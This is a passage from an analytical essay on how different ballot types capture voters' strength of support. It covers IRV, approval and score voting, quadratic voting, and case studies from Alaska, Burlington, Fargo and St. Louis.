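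With three candidates, each voter gives 1 to their favourite, 0 to their last choice, and one of two fixed scores to the candidate in between. The higher score makes the middle candidate more likely to win and the other two less likely. Kim sets the scores so that a voter whose value for the middle candidate is at a certain threshold is indifferent between the two scores. Voters who value that candidate more prefer the higher score, and those who value the candidate less prefer the lower one.

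Kim works through a case with two voters, to which a variant of the theorem applies, where the middle candidate's utility is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The threshold is about 0.71 and the two scores are about 0.85 and 0.35. Expected total utility is 1.625 under Kim's rule and 1.583 under the Borda count, and it would be 1.639 if the candidate with the highest total utility always won. Kim's rule therefore achieves three quarters of the possible gain over the Borda count from using information about intensity, although that gain is small.

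Kim's theorem depends mostly on the assumption that no candidate is special. If voters know that two of the three candidates are popular, as they usually would from polls, they can gain by ranking tactically. Kim shows this for the Borda count. A voter who narrowly prefers an unpopular candidate to a popular one, and detests the other popular one, does better to rank the tolerable popular candidate first. The scores lost all trace of intensity in this same situation, when M and L were the front-runners. The theorem is good evidence that strength of preference can be useful to a committee that knows nothing about its members' leanings, but much weaker evidence that it would be useful in an election for governor.

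Other results limit what such rules can achieve. In *A General Impossibility Theorem on Pareto Efficiency and Bayesian Incentive Compatibility*, Kikuchi and Koriyama (2023) allow voters' preferences to be correlated and the candidates to differ in popularity. They call a rule fully efficient if no other rule would raise some voters' expected utility without lowering anyone else's, and prove that only a dictatorship is both fully efficient and truthful. This is because whenever a rule adds up scores, a voter gains by giving the maximum to their favourite and the minimum to their last choice. Ehlers and colleagues prove that a truthful rule must ignore intensity if its results change smoothly enough as voters' reported utilities change. Kim's rule avoids this because its results jump at the threshold.

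With only two options, voters will send whichever report makes their preferred option likeliest to win, so reporting a stronger preference can't increase a voter's influence on average. *Anonymous voting in a heterogeneous society* (Azrieli, Jain and Kim, 2025) nevertheless describes cases where using intensity helps, if some voters are known to have more at stake than others. In one example, a reform is worth either 10 or −100 to each of two people, and 1 or −1 to a third. The best rule that counts only heads requires unanimity and gives an expected total benefit of 2.625. A rule that uses intensity gets close to 5, because it also adopts the reform when the two people with high stakes want it and the third mildly objects. To keep everyone truthful, though, the rule also has to adopt the reform if all three report −100. That combination would almost never occur, but the result would be hard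 to explain to the people affected.

### Protecting a favourite and supporting a second choice

No practical rule removes every incentive to vote tactically, so reformers choose which incentives to leave in place. A rule satisfies later-no-harm if adding a lower preference to a ballot can never hurt a candidate ranked higher on it. IRV has this property because officials look at a ballot's second preference only after eliminating its first, so M's supporters can rank L second without hurting M.

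Under approval voting, voters can defeat their favourite by also approving their second choice. Suppose L's 40 supporters mark only L, and R's 35 supporters mark both R and M. If M's 25 supporters mark only M, M wins by 60 to 40. If they also mark L, L wins by 65 to 60. This is the main reason to expect bullet voting, in which people approve only one candidate, and bullet voting is common in real approval elections.

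The reverse problem is favourite betrayal, in which a voter can get a better result by putting another candidate above their favourite. R's supporters face it under IRV. If they all rank R first, M is eliminated and L, their least preferred candidate, wins. If six of them rank M first instead, the first count is 40 for L, 31 for M and 29 for R. R is then eliminated, the remaining 29 ballots transfer to M, and M wins by 60 to 40. Under approval voting, marking R can only help R, so R's supporters never have a reason to leave R unmarked, and they can mark M as well.

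FairVote stresses later-no-harm and the Center for Election Science stresses the freedom to support a favourite, each of which is a property of the group's own method. In practice, when a voter would be tempted to withhold support from a second choice or to abandon a favourite depends on how strong a candidate the favourite is.

Supporters of a candidate with 3 percent have little reason to rank someone else first under IRV, because their candidate will be eliminated early and their votes will transfer. Under approval voting, they also have little to lose by marking a front-runner as well. But once a candidate is competitive, these incentives change. Under IRV, a candidate like R can be strong enough to eliminate M but too weak to beat L, which gives R's supporters a reason to rank someone else first. Under approval voting, supporters of a competitive candidate have a reason to stop marking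 the nearest rival. IRV's first preferences may therefore understate a rising candidate's support, while approval totals may understate how many people would accept a candidate as their second choice.

### Charging voters for intensity

Score ballots tempt voters to exaggerate because they give up no more by scoring a candidate 100 than by scoring them 60. Some economists have proposed systems in which voters who express a strong preference on one decision give up influence over others. In 2002 Alessandra Casella described storable votes, for a committee that makes a series of decisions. Members receive a vote for each decision but can save votes and cast several at once on a matter they care about. This leaves fewer for the other decisions, so members have a reason to use their votes where their preferences are strongest. A simpler version for referendums gives everyone one regular vote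 on each proposal and a single bonus vote to add to any one of them.

Matthew Jackson and Hugo Sonnenschein showed in 2007 that linking many copies of the same decision can bring the results close to full efficiency, as Kikuchi and Koriyama note. Roughly, people are allowed to claim a strong preference only as often as such preferences are known to occur, so they save the claim for when it is true.

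In quadratic voting, which the economist Glen Weyl developed, casting v votes on an issue costs v² credits, so one vote costs 1, two cost 4 and three cost 9. Each extra vote costs roughly in proportion to the number already bought. A voter who cares twice as much about an issue as another will therefore buy about twice as many votes, if both think their votes are equally likely to matter. With 100 credits, a voter can cast ten votes on one issue or five on each of four. In 2019, Democrats in Colorado's House of Representatives used a version with 100 tokens each to prioritize spending bills.

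These schemes need several decisions, because a budget discourages exaggeration only if voters have something else to spend it on. In a single election for governor, R's supporters with the cold scores would use all their credits to help M against L, and L's supporters would use all of theirs to help L. Everyone would cast ten votes, and M would win by 600 to 400, the same 60 to 40 split as before. Spreading one budget over all the offices on a ballot would help, but voters with strong views about the governor would then have less say over the sheriff. Charging real money would work for a single election, but a given sum means less to a rich voter than to a poor one.

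Quadratic prices are also vulnerable to collusion. Ten votes cost one person 100 credits, but ten friends can cast one each for a total of 10. An organised group can therefore buy the same influence for far fewer credits than a single voter who feels just as strongly.

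## What the published results of ranked elections show about support

Even when voters rank every candidate honestly, the official results may reflect only part of what they wrote. Information about support can be missing because the ballot doesn't collect it, the counting rule doesn't use it, or the election office doesn't publish it. Ranked ballots record the order of voters' preferences but not their strength. Officials could report the lower preferences, but an ordinary IRV results table leaves most of them out.

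### What a round-by-round table leaves out

Officials usually report an IRV count as a list of totals for each round. For the 100 voters who rank L, M and R, the table looks like this:

| Candidate | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| L | 40 | 65 |
| R | 35 | 35 |
| M | 25 | eliminated |

L's gain of 25 shows the second preferences of M's supporters. The other 75 voters all ranked M second, but those preferences don't appear in the published results because L and R both stayed in until the final round.

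The table would look the same if those 75 voters had all ranked M last. M would then lose to each rival by 75 to 25, instead of beating L by 60 to 40 and R by 65 to 35. The table shows that L beats R, but M might be the strongest of the three or the weakest.

### The squeeze on centre candidates

Bristow-Johnson (2023), in *The failure of Instant Runoff to accomplish the purpose*, explains why this omission tends to hurt candidates in the middle. In a final round between L and R, a ballot that ranks L above R counts for L, however low it ranks them both. In earlier rounds it counts only for the highest-ranked candidate remaining. A centre candidate usually has many second preferences from both wings, while a candidate on one wing gets few from the other, so ignoring second preferences hurts the centre candidate most.

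A candidate's published share of first preferences can depend heavily on how close the neighbouring candidates are. Suppose voters are spread evenly along a scale from 0 to 100 and prefer whichever candidate is nearest. L stands at 40, M at 50 and R at 60. Only the voters between 45 and 55 put M first, so M gets 10 percent and L and R get 45 percent each. Yet M would beat either of them in a two-way race by 55 to 45. If L and R move out to 20 and 80, M's first preferences rise to 30 percent, although neither M nor any voter has changed position.

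When L and R are equally far from M, M avoids elimination only if L is below about 17 and R is above about 83. If every rival is outside that middle range, a candidate inside it gets at least a third of the first preferences and can't finish last. *The Moderating Effect of Instant Runoff Voting* (2023) calls such a range an exclusion zone, because one candidate inside it prevents anyone outside it from winning. So when voters are evenly spread, the rivals who can get a centrist eliminated are fairly moderate themselves. Centrists can fare worse when voters cluster on the two wings.

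Incomplete ballots weaken the effect, since voters who rank only one candidate have no second preference to ignore. Earlier simulations with complete rankings had found that Condorcet methods elected much more moderate winners than IRV did. *Candidate Moderation under Instant Runoff and Condorcet Voting* simulated American electorates from survey data and found that most of that difference disappeared when some voters ranked only part of the field.

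### Alaska's special election in 2022

In August 2022 Alaska held its first statewide IRV election, to fill the US House seat of Don Young, who had died in office. The candidates were Mary Peltola, a Democrat, and two Republicans, Nick Begich and the former governor Sarah Palin.

| Candidate | First round | Final round |
|---|---|---|
| Peltola | 75,799 (40.2%) | 91,266 (51.5%) |
| Palin | 58,973 (31.3%) | 86,026 (48.5%) |
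| Begich | 53,810 (28.5%) | eliminated |

Of Begich's ballots, 27,053 passed to Palin and 15,467 to Peltola, and 11,290 named neither. Peltola won.

The official tables contained no second preferences from the 134,772 people who had ranked Peltola or Palin first. Clelland (2023), in *Ranked Choice Voting And Condorcet Failure in the Alaska 2022 Special Election*, points out that nobody could have identified the Condorcet winner from those tables alone. On September 8, about three weeks after the election, the state released its cast vote record, a file of the rankings on each scanned ballot. Graham-Squire and McCune (2022), in *A Mathematical Analysis of the 2022 Alaska Special Election for US House*, used it to reconstruct the head-to-head results:

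- Begich beats Peltola by 87,859 to 79,451.
- Begich beats Palin by 101,217 to 63,618.
- Peltola beats Palin by 91,266 to 86,026, as in the official final round.

Begich came last in the official results but was the Condorcet winner. 81,456 voters ranked him second, more than ranked any candidate first, and the count used none of those preferences. Palin lost to both rivals head-to-head, but if she hadn't run and voters had ranked the other two in the same order, Begich would have won.

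Graham-Squire and McCune don't think the case discredits IRV. The race was close, Palin was unusually polarising, and Peltola's supporters could have objected just as strongly if the candidate with the fewest first preferences had won.

Alaska voters adopted ranked choice voting in 2020, and the state still uses it, according to *Alaska voters aren't ditching ranked choice voting, top-four primaries* (Lopez, 2026). The final count in November 2026 was 54 to 46 percent against repeal, according to the FairVote article *Results in Alaska’s 2026 ranked choice voting elections* (Huang, 2026). The state certified the results on November 23.

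### Burlington's mayoral election in 2009

Burlington, Vermont, produced a similar result in its second IRV election for mayor. RCVis' *Burlington 2009 Mayoral Election* gives the rounds as follows, leaving aside 71 first preferences for a Green candidate and write-ins:

| Candidate | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurt Wright (Republican) | 2,951 | 3,294 | 4,061 |
| Bob Kiss (Progressive) | 2,585 | 2,981 | 4,313 |
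| Andy Montroll (Democrat) | 2,063 | 2,554 | eliminated |
| Dan Smith (independent) | 1,306 | eliminated | |

Kiss won the final round with 51.5 percent. *Kiss Wins in Instant Runoff Voting* (Slota, 2009), a news report from election night, gave only the first and last rounds, which showed Montroll in third place with 23 percent. Bristow-Johnson later compiled the head-to-head results from the city's ballot files. Montroll beat Kiss by 4,064 to 3,476 and Wright by 4,597 to 3,664.

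Wright's supporters had the most reason to be annoyed. Of those still backing him in the second round, 1,510 had ranked Montroll next and preferred Kiss least. If 371 of them had put Montroll first, Wright would have been eliminated in that round and Montroll would have beaten Kiss. Burlington repealed IRV the following year. Sightline reports that in March 2021 the city's voters decided, 64 percent to 34 percent, to bring back ranked ballots for city council elections.

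### How often this happens

*An Examination of Ranked Choice Voting in the United States, 2004-2022* (Graham-Squire and McCune, 2023) analysed 182 elections in which nobody had a majority of first preferences. One of them, a Minneapolis council race, had no Condorcet winner. IRV elected the Condorcet winner in 179 of the other 181, and the two exceptions are the only known American cases up to 2022. Including the many elections with a first-round majority would make the failure rate lower, since a candidate whom most voters rank first must also be the Condorcet winner.

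The order in which candidates are eliminated is also usually a fair guide to how close they came to winning. *Simpler Than You Think* (2026) calculated how many extra ballots each losing candidate would have needed to win. In 92 of 106 single-winner races in New York City in 2021 and Alaska in 2024, the order of elimination fully matched the candidates' closeness to victory. When the comparison included only candidates who could have won with fairly few extra ballots, the two orders fully matched in 104 races.

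That evidence is reassuring about who won and roughly in what order the others finished. But a losing candidate's percentage isn't a good measure of support, because it can omit most of the second preferences for them even when they finish in the right place. In New York's 2021 Democratic primary for mayor, Maya Wiley was eliminated in third place with 254,728 votes, 12,204 behind Kathryn Garcia. Garcia then lost to Eric Adams by 7,197 votes. The official table covers eight rounds, but it doesn't show how Wiley would have done against Adams, because it omits the lower preferences of Garcia's remaining supporters.

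### Totals that overstate support

Round-by-round tables can also make candidates look more popular than they are. L's 65 votes in the final round include 25 from M's supporters, who rate L at only 40 out of 100 in both sets of scores. If 50 means approval, 40 of the 100 voters approve of L. In Alaska, 15,467 of Peltola's final votes came from people who had ranked Begich first. Some of them may have liked her, and others may only have wanted to stop Palin.

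The final percentage also leaves out exhausted ballots, which list no remaining candidate. Peltola won 51.5 percent of the ballots still in the count, but 48.4 percent of the 188,582 ballots in the first round. In New York, 140,202 ballots were exhausted by the final round, almost twenty times the margin between Adams and Garcia. Adams won 50.4 percent of the remaining ballots but about 43 percent of all ballots.

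In Graham-Squire and McCune's set of 182 ranked elections, 95 winners finished without a majority of all the ballots cast. The lowest share was 24.3 percent, for a seat on San Francisco's Board of Supervisors in 2010. Some cities limit how many candidates a voter may rank. Winners fell short of a majority in 57 of the 72 elections where that limit made a complete ranking impossible, and in 38 of the 110 where voters could rank everyone.

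Exhausted ballots rarely seem to change the winner. *Simpler Than You Think* used several models to fill in the missing preferences and found that completing the ballots would be very unlikely to change the result in 107 of 110 elections. The percentages are still misleading as measures of support. In Alaska's 2026 race for governor, Jonathan Kreiss-Tomkins won outright with 51.0 percent of first preferences. FairVote ran the remaining rounds anyway, using the state's ballot records, and put his final share at 57.4 percent. Part of that increase came from Republicans who ranked him above the last remaining Republican, and part came only from exhausted ballots leaving the total.

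Reconstructed head-to-head results have the same weakness. Begich and Montroll were Condorcet winners, but neither had a majority of all ballots in his closest contest. Begich's 87,859 votes against Peltola were 46.6 percent of all ballots, because 21,272 people ranked only Palin and so expressed no preference between the other two. Montroll's 4,064 votes against Kiss were about 45 percent of Burlington's ballots.

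A Condorcet winner may also be few voters' favourite and only mildly liked by the rest, as M is with the cold scores. In Alaska, Peltola's supporters who ranked a second candidate preferred Begich to Palin by ten to one, which could reflect affection for Begich or dread of Palin. Bristow-Johnson wouldn't count mild support against Begich or Montroll, because he thinks an election should count people and give a mild preference the same weight as an enthusiastic one.

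### The case for first preferences

Defenders of IRV argue that first preferences measure something that the other rankings don't. Voters can give a first preference to only one candidate, whereas adding a second preference under IRV can't hurt their first choice. Nearly 72 percent of Alaska's voters ranked Begich first or second, but in a three-candidate race that may only mean that most people liked someone else less. Rob Richie, then FairVote's president, took this position in Mantell (2022), *73% of Alaska Voters Ranked Multiple Candidates in Special U.S. House Election*: "You don't win when you finish last". He also acknowledged that Begich looked well placed to beat Peltola in a two-candidate race.

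IRV's first preferences are also likely to be more honest than plurality votes, at least for minor candidates. Under plurality, a Libertarian's supporters have to choose between voting for their favourite and influencing the contest between the leaders. In Alaska's 2026 House race they could do both. Huang reports that 34 percent of the ballots that ranked the Libertarian Jim McDermott first eventually counted for the independent Bill Hill and 29 percent for Begich, who won. In Ohio's Senate race the same month, where voters could choose only one candidate, 222,781 people voted for a Libertarian or an independent socialist and so could not help decide between the front-runners. Others who liked those two candidates presumably voted for someone else, so the official totals don't include them.

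This argument is strongest for candidates with no chance of winning, whose supporters risk little by ranking them first. It is weaker for someone like Wright, whose supporters could have got a better result by ranking someone else first. Even honest first preferences measure only how many people like a candidate best, so a candidate who is everybody's close second choice would score zero.

### What full ballot records add

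Election offices can recover some of the lost information about support, without changing the ballot or the winner, by publishing the cast vote record. Alaska now posts its record on election night and updates it as counting continues. In 2022, publication took about three weeks. Analysing the record still requires expertise. In *2022 Special General Election for U.S. Representative* (2022), the Alaska Division of Elections says that the data file omits hand-counted ballots and the names of write-in candidates, and that the division can't help voters analyse it. Researchers also have to decide how to treat skipped and duplicate rankings, which is why Graham-Squire and McCune's two studies of the 2022 election differ by a few ballots.

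A table of head-to-head results would be easier to read. It would need three lines for L, M and R, and six for the four candidates that Alaska allows on a general-election ballot. Bristow-Johnson adds that each precinct could publish its own table, and anyone could add up the tables to check the total. IRV rounds don't add up like this, because different precincts might eliminate different candidates. Alaska does publish a separate IRV count for each precinct, but only for information.

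Even a complete record of ranked ballots omits the size of the gaps between candidates and whether voters find any of them acceptable. Warm and cold scores produce identical files if they put the candidates in the same order. Blank rankings offer a clue about acceptability, since polling that Mantell cites found that 75 percent of the Alaskans who ranked only one candidate did so because they liked nobody else. But campaigns also affect how many candidates people rank. Palin discouraged her supporters from ranking others in 2022. In 2026, Republican politicians urged theirs to "rank the red", and more than two thirds of the people who ranked a Republican first for governor also named a second choice.

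A ranking that a voter did fill in is harder to interpret. Clelland used the 2022 record to work out how many approvals each candidate could have received, assuming that everyone approved of their first choice and nobody approved of their last. Begich's total could have been anything from 53,810, if nobody approved of a second choice, to 135,266, if everyone did. He would finish last at the low end and win easily at the high end. If the same share of each candidate's supporters who named a second choice also approved of it, he would overtake Peltola once that share reached a little over a third.

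## What approval and score totals show about support

Clelland could give only a wide range for Begich's approvals because Alaska's ballots did not record which candidates voters found acceptable. Approval ballots record this, and their advocates say the totals are easy to read because marking one candidate does not stop a voter from marking others. California Approves' *Pledge to bring Approval Voting to California*, part of a campaign for a 2028 initiative on the state's primaries, promises to reveal "how much overall support each candidate truly has". Hamlin (2022), in *Fargo’s Second Approval Voting Election Runs Smoothly*, makes the same claim about a mayoral election in North Dakota, saying the extra votes let losing candidates "see their true support".

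With the warm scores, all 100 voters approve of M, while IRV's official table would list 25 votes for M. If a near-copy of M joined the race, it might take half of M's first preferences, but M's approval total would not change as long as voters kept the same approval threshold.

### Enthusiasm and hedging

Suppose a voter would score four candidates 100 (A), 60 (B), 20 (C) and 0 (D). *Approval voting in Fargo North Dakota, St.Louis Missouri, and versus IRV* (Smith, 2022) gives the usual advice for casting the most effective ballot, which is to estimate how good the winner is likely to be and approve every better candidate.

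| Even contest between | Expected value of the winner | Candidates marked |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 80 | A |
| B and C | 40 | A, B |
| C and D | 10 | A, B, C |

The voter's opinions are the same in every row. In the last row, the voter approves C despite thinking poorly of C, because the voter fears D. In the first row, the voter doesn't approve B, because B threatens A. So a candidate's total can rise because a feared rival has become a contender, or fall because the candidate has become one.

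Voters lose little by approving a candidate who has no chance of winning, so minor candidates' approval totals probably reflect sincere support better than their plurality totals do. For the same reason, an approval doesn't show that the voter would stay loyal if the candidate became a serious contender.

### One set of rankings, many results

Saari and Van Newenhizen (1988), in *The problem of indeterminacy in approval, multiple, and truncated voting systems*, built a formal objection on this movable threshold. Their example has the same rankings as the 15 people choosing a drink, six of whom put milk first, five beer and four wine. If nobody marks their last choice, the totals are:

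- Milk: 6
- Beer: 5, plus the number of wine drinkers who also mark beer (up to 4)
- Wine: 4, plus the number of milk and beer drinkers who also mark wine (up to 11)

If everyone marks only their favourite, milk wins with 6 votes to beer's 5 and wine's 4. If two of the wine drinkers also mark beer and one other person also marks wine, beer wins with 7. If all the milk and beer drinkers also mark wine, wine wins with 15. All of these votes are honest, because nobody marks a drink while leaving one they like better unmarked. Five of the six possible finishing orders can occur, and a group twice as large could produce all six.

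Saari and Van Newenhizen proved that, for any number of candidates that is three or more, there are sets of rankings from which approval voting can produce every possible finishing order. This can happen even when there is a Condorcet winner whom plurality voting would elect. The theorem also covers score voting, and the Borda count when it accepts incomplete rankings, because both let voters with the same ranking award different points.

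Brams, Fishburn and Merrill (1988), in *The responsiveness of approval voting*, replied that this flexibility is a virtue. Voters with the same ranking can have different utilities, and choosing how many candidates to approve lets some of that difference affect the result. They added that the Borda count, which Saari and Van Newenhizen favoured, is highly vulnerable to tactical voting. Brams and Sanver (2005), in *Critical Strategies Under Approval Voting*, went further and argued that voters' judgements of who is acceptable should take precedence over the usual standards, such as electing the Condorcet winner.

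They also showed how to tell which candidates can't win when voters cast honest approval ballots. A candidate can't win if the voters who rank some rival first and the candidate last outnumber those who prefer the candidate to that rival. Among the 100 voters, 40 rank L first and R last, while only 35 prefer R to L, so R can't win. Either L or M can. L wins with the cold scores and M with the warm scores, so the outcome in this example depends on the strength of voters' preferences, which the rankings don't record.

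Saari and Van Newenhizen's rejoinder, *Is approval voting an 'unmitigated evil'?* (1988), argues that most sets of rankings leave the result open in this way, so that small changes in how many candidates people mark can change the winner, and a small maverick group might decide an election. The reply by Brams and his co-authors works only to the extent that voters' approval thresholds follow their opinions of the candidates. The voter with scores of 100, 60, 20 and 0 marked one, two or three candidates depending on the polls, and the totals can't separate that kind of variation from a real difference in how much people like the candidates.

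### Shares of ballots and shares of approvals

Officials can also make a total misleading by dividing it by the number of approvals instead of the number of ballots. With the warm scores, the 100 ballots contain 175 approvals, so M has approvals on 100 percent of ballots but only 57 percent of all approvals. The same 40 voters approve of L with both sets of scores, yet L's share of approvals falls from 40 percent with the cold scores to 23 percent with the warm ones because more people also approve of M. Dividing by all approvals removes the independence between candidates that advocates value.

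Fargo, North Dakota, was the first American city to use approval voting. According to Hamlin, the Secretary of State reported the city's results as shares of approvals in two consecutive elections, although a statute required shares of ballots. The table shows the difference for the 2022 mayoral election, using Smith's vote counts and Hamlin's corrected average of 1.37 approvals per ballot.

| Candidate | Approvals | Share of approvals | Share of ballots (approximate) |
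|---|---|---|---|
| Tim Mahoney | 9,755 | 41% | 56% |
| Arlette Preston | 4,837 | 20% | 28% |
| Shannon Roers Jones | 3,741 | 16% | 21% |
| Hukun Dabar | 2,729 | 11% | 16% |
| Michael Borgie | 1,353 | 6% | 8% |
| Sheri Fercho | 924 | 4% | 5% |
| Dustin Elliott | 575 | 2% | 3% |

When counted correctly, the ballots show that more than half the voters approved of Mahoney, the incumbent, but the state's method made him look like an ordinary plurality winner. Both methods rank the candidates in the same order.

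People who agree on the right denominator can still get its value wrong. Smith put Mahoney at 65 percent, which implies about 2,400 fewer ballots than Hamlin's average does. A more serious error affected Fargo's first approval election, held in June 2020 for two City Commission seats. *Fargo's First Approval Voting Election* (Raleigh 2020) originally used a count of 18,805 ballots but now uses 23,819. On the corrected count, the winners, John Strand and Arlette Preston, received approvals on 44 and 42 percent of ballots. On the old count, the same votes would have come to about 56 and 53 percent, giving both winners majorities.

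Ballotpedia's *Approval voting* reports that Fargo used approval voting from 2020 to 2024 and that Governor Kelly Armstrong signed a state ban on April 15, 2025. The law also bans ranked choice voting, which no North Dakota jurisdiction was using, and voids any conflicting city ordinance. Fargo voters had adopted approval voting in 2018 by 63.5 to 36.5 percent. Josh Boschee was elected mayor on June 9, 2026, in the first city election after the ban (Nelson 2026, *June 9 City of Fargo election results are certified*).

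### St. Louis

St. Louis, now the only American city with approval voting, uses it in a primary that sends the two most-approved candidates to a general election. In the first mayoral primary under this system, in March 2021, voters cast 44,571 ballots with 69,661 approvals, an average of 1.56 per ballot. approval.vote's *St Louis, MO Mayor* (2021) lists Tishaura Jones as approved on 57.0 percent of ballots, Cara Spencer on 46.4, Lewis Reed on 38.6 and Andrew Jones on 14.4. Tishaura Jones then beat Spencer in the general election with 52 percent of the vote.

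The two met again in 2025. Unlike the totals, the city's ballot records show which combinations of candidates people marked. The table draws on approval.vote's *St. Louis, MO Mayor* (2025) and Electorama's *St. Louis 2025 Mayoral Election*, which both analysed the records of 34,945 ballots.

| Candidate | Approvals | Share of ballots | Ballots marking only this candidate | Share of the candidate's supporters |
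|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cara Spencer | 23,826 | 68.2% | 14,588 | 61.2% |
| Tishaura Jones | 11,612 | 33.2% | 6,730 | 58.0% |
| Michael Butler | 8,701 | 24.9% | 1,359 | 15.6% |
| Andrew Jones | 4,769 | 13.6% | 805 | 16.9% |

Unlike Alaska's ranked ballots, these approval ballots don't record which candidate each voter liked most. Butler was the favourite of at least the 1,359 people who approved only him and at most all 8,701 who approved him, so his share of first preferences could have been anywhere from 4 to 25 percent. On a choose-one ballot, he might have looked like a fringe candidate or a strong third. The approval total does show that about a quarter of the voters were willing to support him.

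The gaps in the record don't affect who should have won. If we assume that people prefer the candidates they mark to those they don't, 20,701 voters preferred Spencer to Tishaura Jones, 18,553 preferred Spencer to Butler and 20,625 preferred Spencer to Andrew Jones. Each figure is more than half of all ballots, so Spencer was the Condorcet winner regardless of how voters would have ordered the candidates they marked together. Saari and Van Newenhizen's theorem is about possible outcomes, but no plausible shift in approval thresholds would have changed the leader in this election.

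The general elections offer a rough check on the approval totals. Between 2021 and 2025, Tishaura Jones's approval fell from 57 to 33 percent and Spencer's rose from 46 to 68. Spencer received 48 percent of the vote in the 2021 general election. In 2025 Spencer won with 64.1 percent to Jones's 35.8, according to Ballotpedia's *Mayoral election in St. Louis, Missouri, 2025 (March 4 top two primary)*. The approval totals moved in the same direction as the head-to-head votes, but by somewhat more.

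Approval totals matched runoff results less well in council races. According to FairVote, three of the 2021 runoffs went to the candidate who came second in the approval round. In Ward 17, the leader had 69 percent approval and the eventual winner had 46 percent. FairVote concludes that approval totals can't identify who would win a two-candidate race. But turnout was 30 percent higher in the general election, so a different electorate may explain some of the reversals. The extra month of campaigning may also explain some of them.

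FairVote also cites the political scientist David Kimball, who found that voters in majority-White wards were more likely to mark several candidates than voters in majority-Black wards. If so, the totals partly reflect where voters mark more candidates, and White voters probably had more influence on who became a finalist.

### How many voters mark only one candidate

Most voters in these elections marked a single candidate. In the 2025 mayoral primary, 67.2 percent marked one, 26.1 percent marked two and 6.7 percent marked more, an average of 1.40 approvals per ballot. The average was lower in contests that attract less attention, at 1.2 for comptroller (approval.vote's *St. Louis, MO Comptroller*, 2025) and 1.1 for Ward 11 alderman (approval.vote's *St. Louis, MO Alderman*, 2025). Both races had three candidates and two places in the general election. Fargo's 2022 race for mayor had seven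 candidates and an average of 1.37, so at least 63 percent of voters marked only one, if nobody left the race blank.

FairVote sees this as evidence that approval voting collapses towards plurality voting, because people fear that a second mark will defeat their favourite. Politicians in Fargo seem to have agreed. Mahoney expected every candidate to say "just vote once because that has more power as a vote", and Roers Jones warned that extra votes dilute a ballot. In a poll after the 2022 election, 60 percent of respondents said they had voted for one candidate for mayor, and 30 percent said they had voted strategically. By contrast, 71 percent of voters in ranked elections rank more than one candidate.

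That last comparison is only a rough one. A voter who ranks someone second only has to prefer that person to the remaining candidates, while a voter who approves a second candidate gives both the same support. Someone who likes only one candidate should approve only that one, but may still rank the others.

FairVote's *New Lessons from Problems with Approval Voting in Practice* has a better test, from a 2016 online poll by the Independent Party of Oregon. The 1,549 participants approved an average of 1.38 options from a list of seven presidential candidates and "none of the above", and more than 70 percent marked only one. With the same ballot design, people approved an average of nearly four out of five proposals on government transparency. FairVote says this is because nobody feared hurting a favourite proposal. Someone can also sincerely want all five transparency measures and only one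 president.

The Oregon poll also shows how bullet voting can distort the totals. Donald Trump received almost as many approvals as Bernie Sanders (469 to 488), but 76 percent of Trump's supporters marked no one else, compared with 39.5 percent of Sanders's. FairVote argues that most people who left Trump unmarked would have preferred several other candidates to him, and that Sanders would easily have beaten him in a runoff. The ballots can't confirm this, because people who marked neither man recorded no preference between them.

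The Center for Election Science interprets similar averages the opposite way. Its *St. Louis voters use new approval voting system in March primary election* presents the 1.56 votes per ballot in 2021 as proof that many people used their new freedom to approve more than one candidate. Raleigh compares the 1.8 approvals per ballot in Fargo's 2020 commission race with 1.6 in 2018, when voters could choose up to two candidates. In 2022 the commission average was 2.90, well above the old limit. The Center's 2020 poll of 505 likely voters found that 69 percent felt able to vote for their favourite without worrying about electability. The Center agrees in *Bullet voting* that if everybody voted for only one candidate, the outcome would match a plurality election, so on that view the worst case is the system most cities already have.

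Other elections have produced higher averages. The Fulcrum's *Actually, approval voting beats RCV* reports an average of 1.81 approvals among four candidates in a Dartmouth College trustee election, so between 19 and 60 percent of ballots were bullet votes. *The "bullet voting" bugaboo* cites a 2002 French trial in which voters approved of an average of 3.15 of the 16 presidential candidates, though the trial ballots did not affect the result, so voters had no reason to withhold approvals.

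Smith's defence is that bullet voting often makes sense for supporters of a front-runner, but not for supporters of a candidate with no chance of winning. On that basis, Smith predicted 1.4 to 1.9 approvals per ballot in Fargo's mayoral race and welcomed the initial figure of 1.59. The corrected figure of 1.37 is just below the predicted range, which is too wide to be much of a test.

The St. Louis records are better evidence for the pattern than the averages are. About 60 percent of each front-runner's supporters marked nobody else, compared with about 16 percent of the supporters of Butler and Andrew Jones. This suggests that, for minor candidates, the ballot works much as its advocates hope, because their supporters can also mark a front-runner, but that it works less well between the leaders.

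### Numerical scales and unknown candidates

Score ballots replace an approval ballot's single threshold with several steps, and the numbers printed on the ballot can affect how people use those steps. A scale of 0, 1 and 2 is arithmetically equivalent to one of −1, 0 and 1 if every voter grades every candidate, because subtracting 1 from every grade lowers all the candidates' totals by the same amount.

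People may not treat the two scales as equivalent, however. Suppose the 100 voters with the cold scores use the first scale to give 2 to their favourite, 0 to anyone they scored 10 or less, and 1 to anyone in between. L gets 105, R 70 and M 50. On the second scale, they give 1 to their favourite and −1 to their last choice, but the 75 voters who scored M at 10 think M is dull rather than bad, so they give M a 0. The totals become 25 for M, 5 for L and −30 for R. M goes from last to first because 0 meant "bad" on the first scale and "neither good nor bad" on the second.

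In *Some regrettable grading scale effects under different versions of evaluative voting*, Baujard, Igersheim and Lebon (2020) found that French voters used supposedly equivalent grading scales differently, particularly when a scale included negative grades. A score total is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the scale, and comparing totals from elections with different scales is even riskier.

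Candidates whom voters don't know are a further problem. Suppose a newcomer, N, enters the race with the 100 voters. Only 20 have heard of N, and they give N an average of 90 out of 100. The other 80 leave N's line blank. Officials could treat the blanks in several ways:

| Treatment of a blank | N's average |
|---|---|
| Counts as 0 | 18 |
| Counts as the midpoint, 50 | 58 |
| Officials leave it out | 90 |

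With the warm scores, M averages 85, so N would win under the last method with scores from only 20 people. Requiring a minimum number of scores would prevent that, but somebody has to choose the minimum. With the cold scores, L averages 50, and N would win even if each blank counted as 50. Counting blanks as 0 is safer because the 80 voters who know nothing about N can't help elect N, but it also treats them as if they had judged N and found nothing to like.

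An approval ballot counts an unmarked name as no approval, whether the voter dislikes the candidate or has never heard of them. If only 20 of 100 voters know a newcomer, N, and all 20 approve, N's total is 20 percent. A candidate whom everyone knows and 80 percent reject would have the same total. N might do much better next time with more publicity, and the other candidate probably wouldn't, but a donor or prospective volunteer can't tell the two apart from the published result.

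## Experiments comparing support under different ballots

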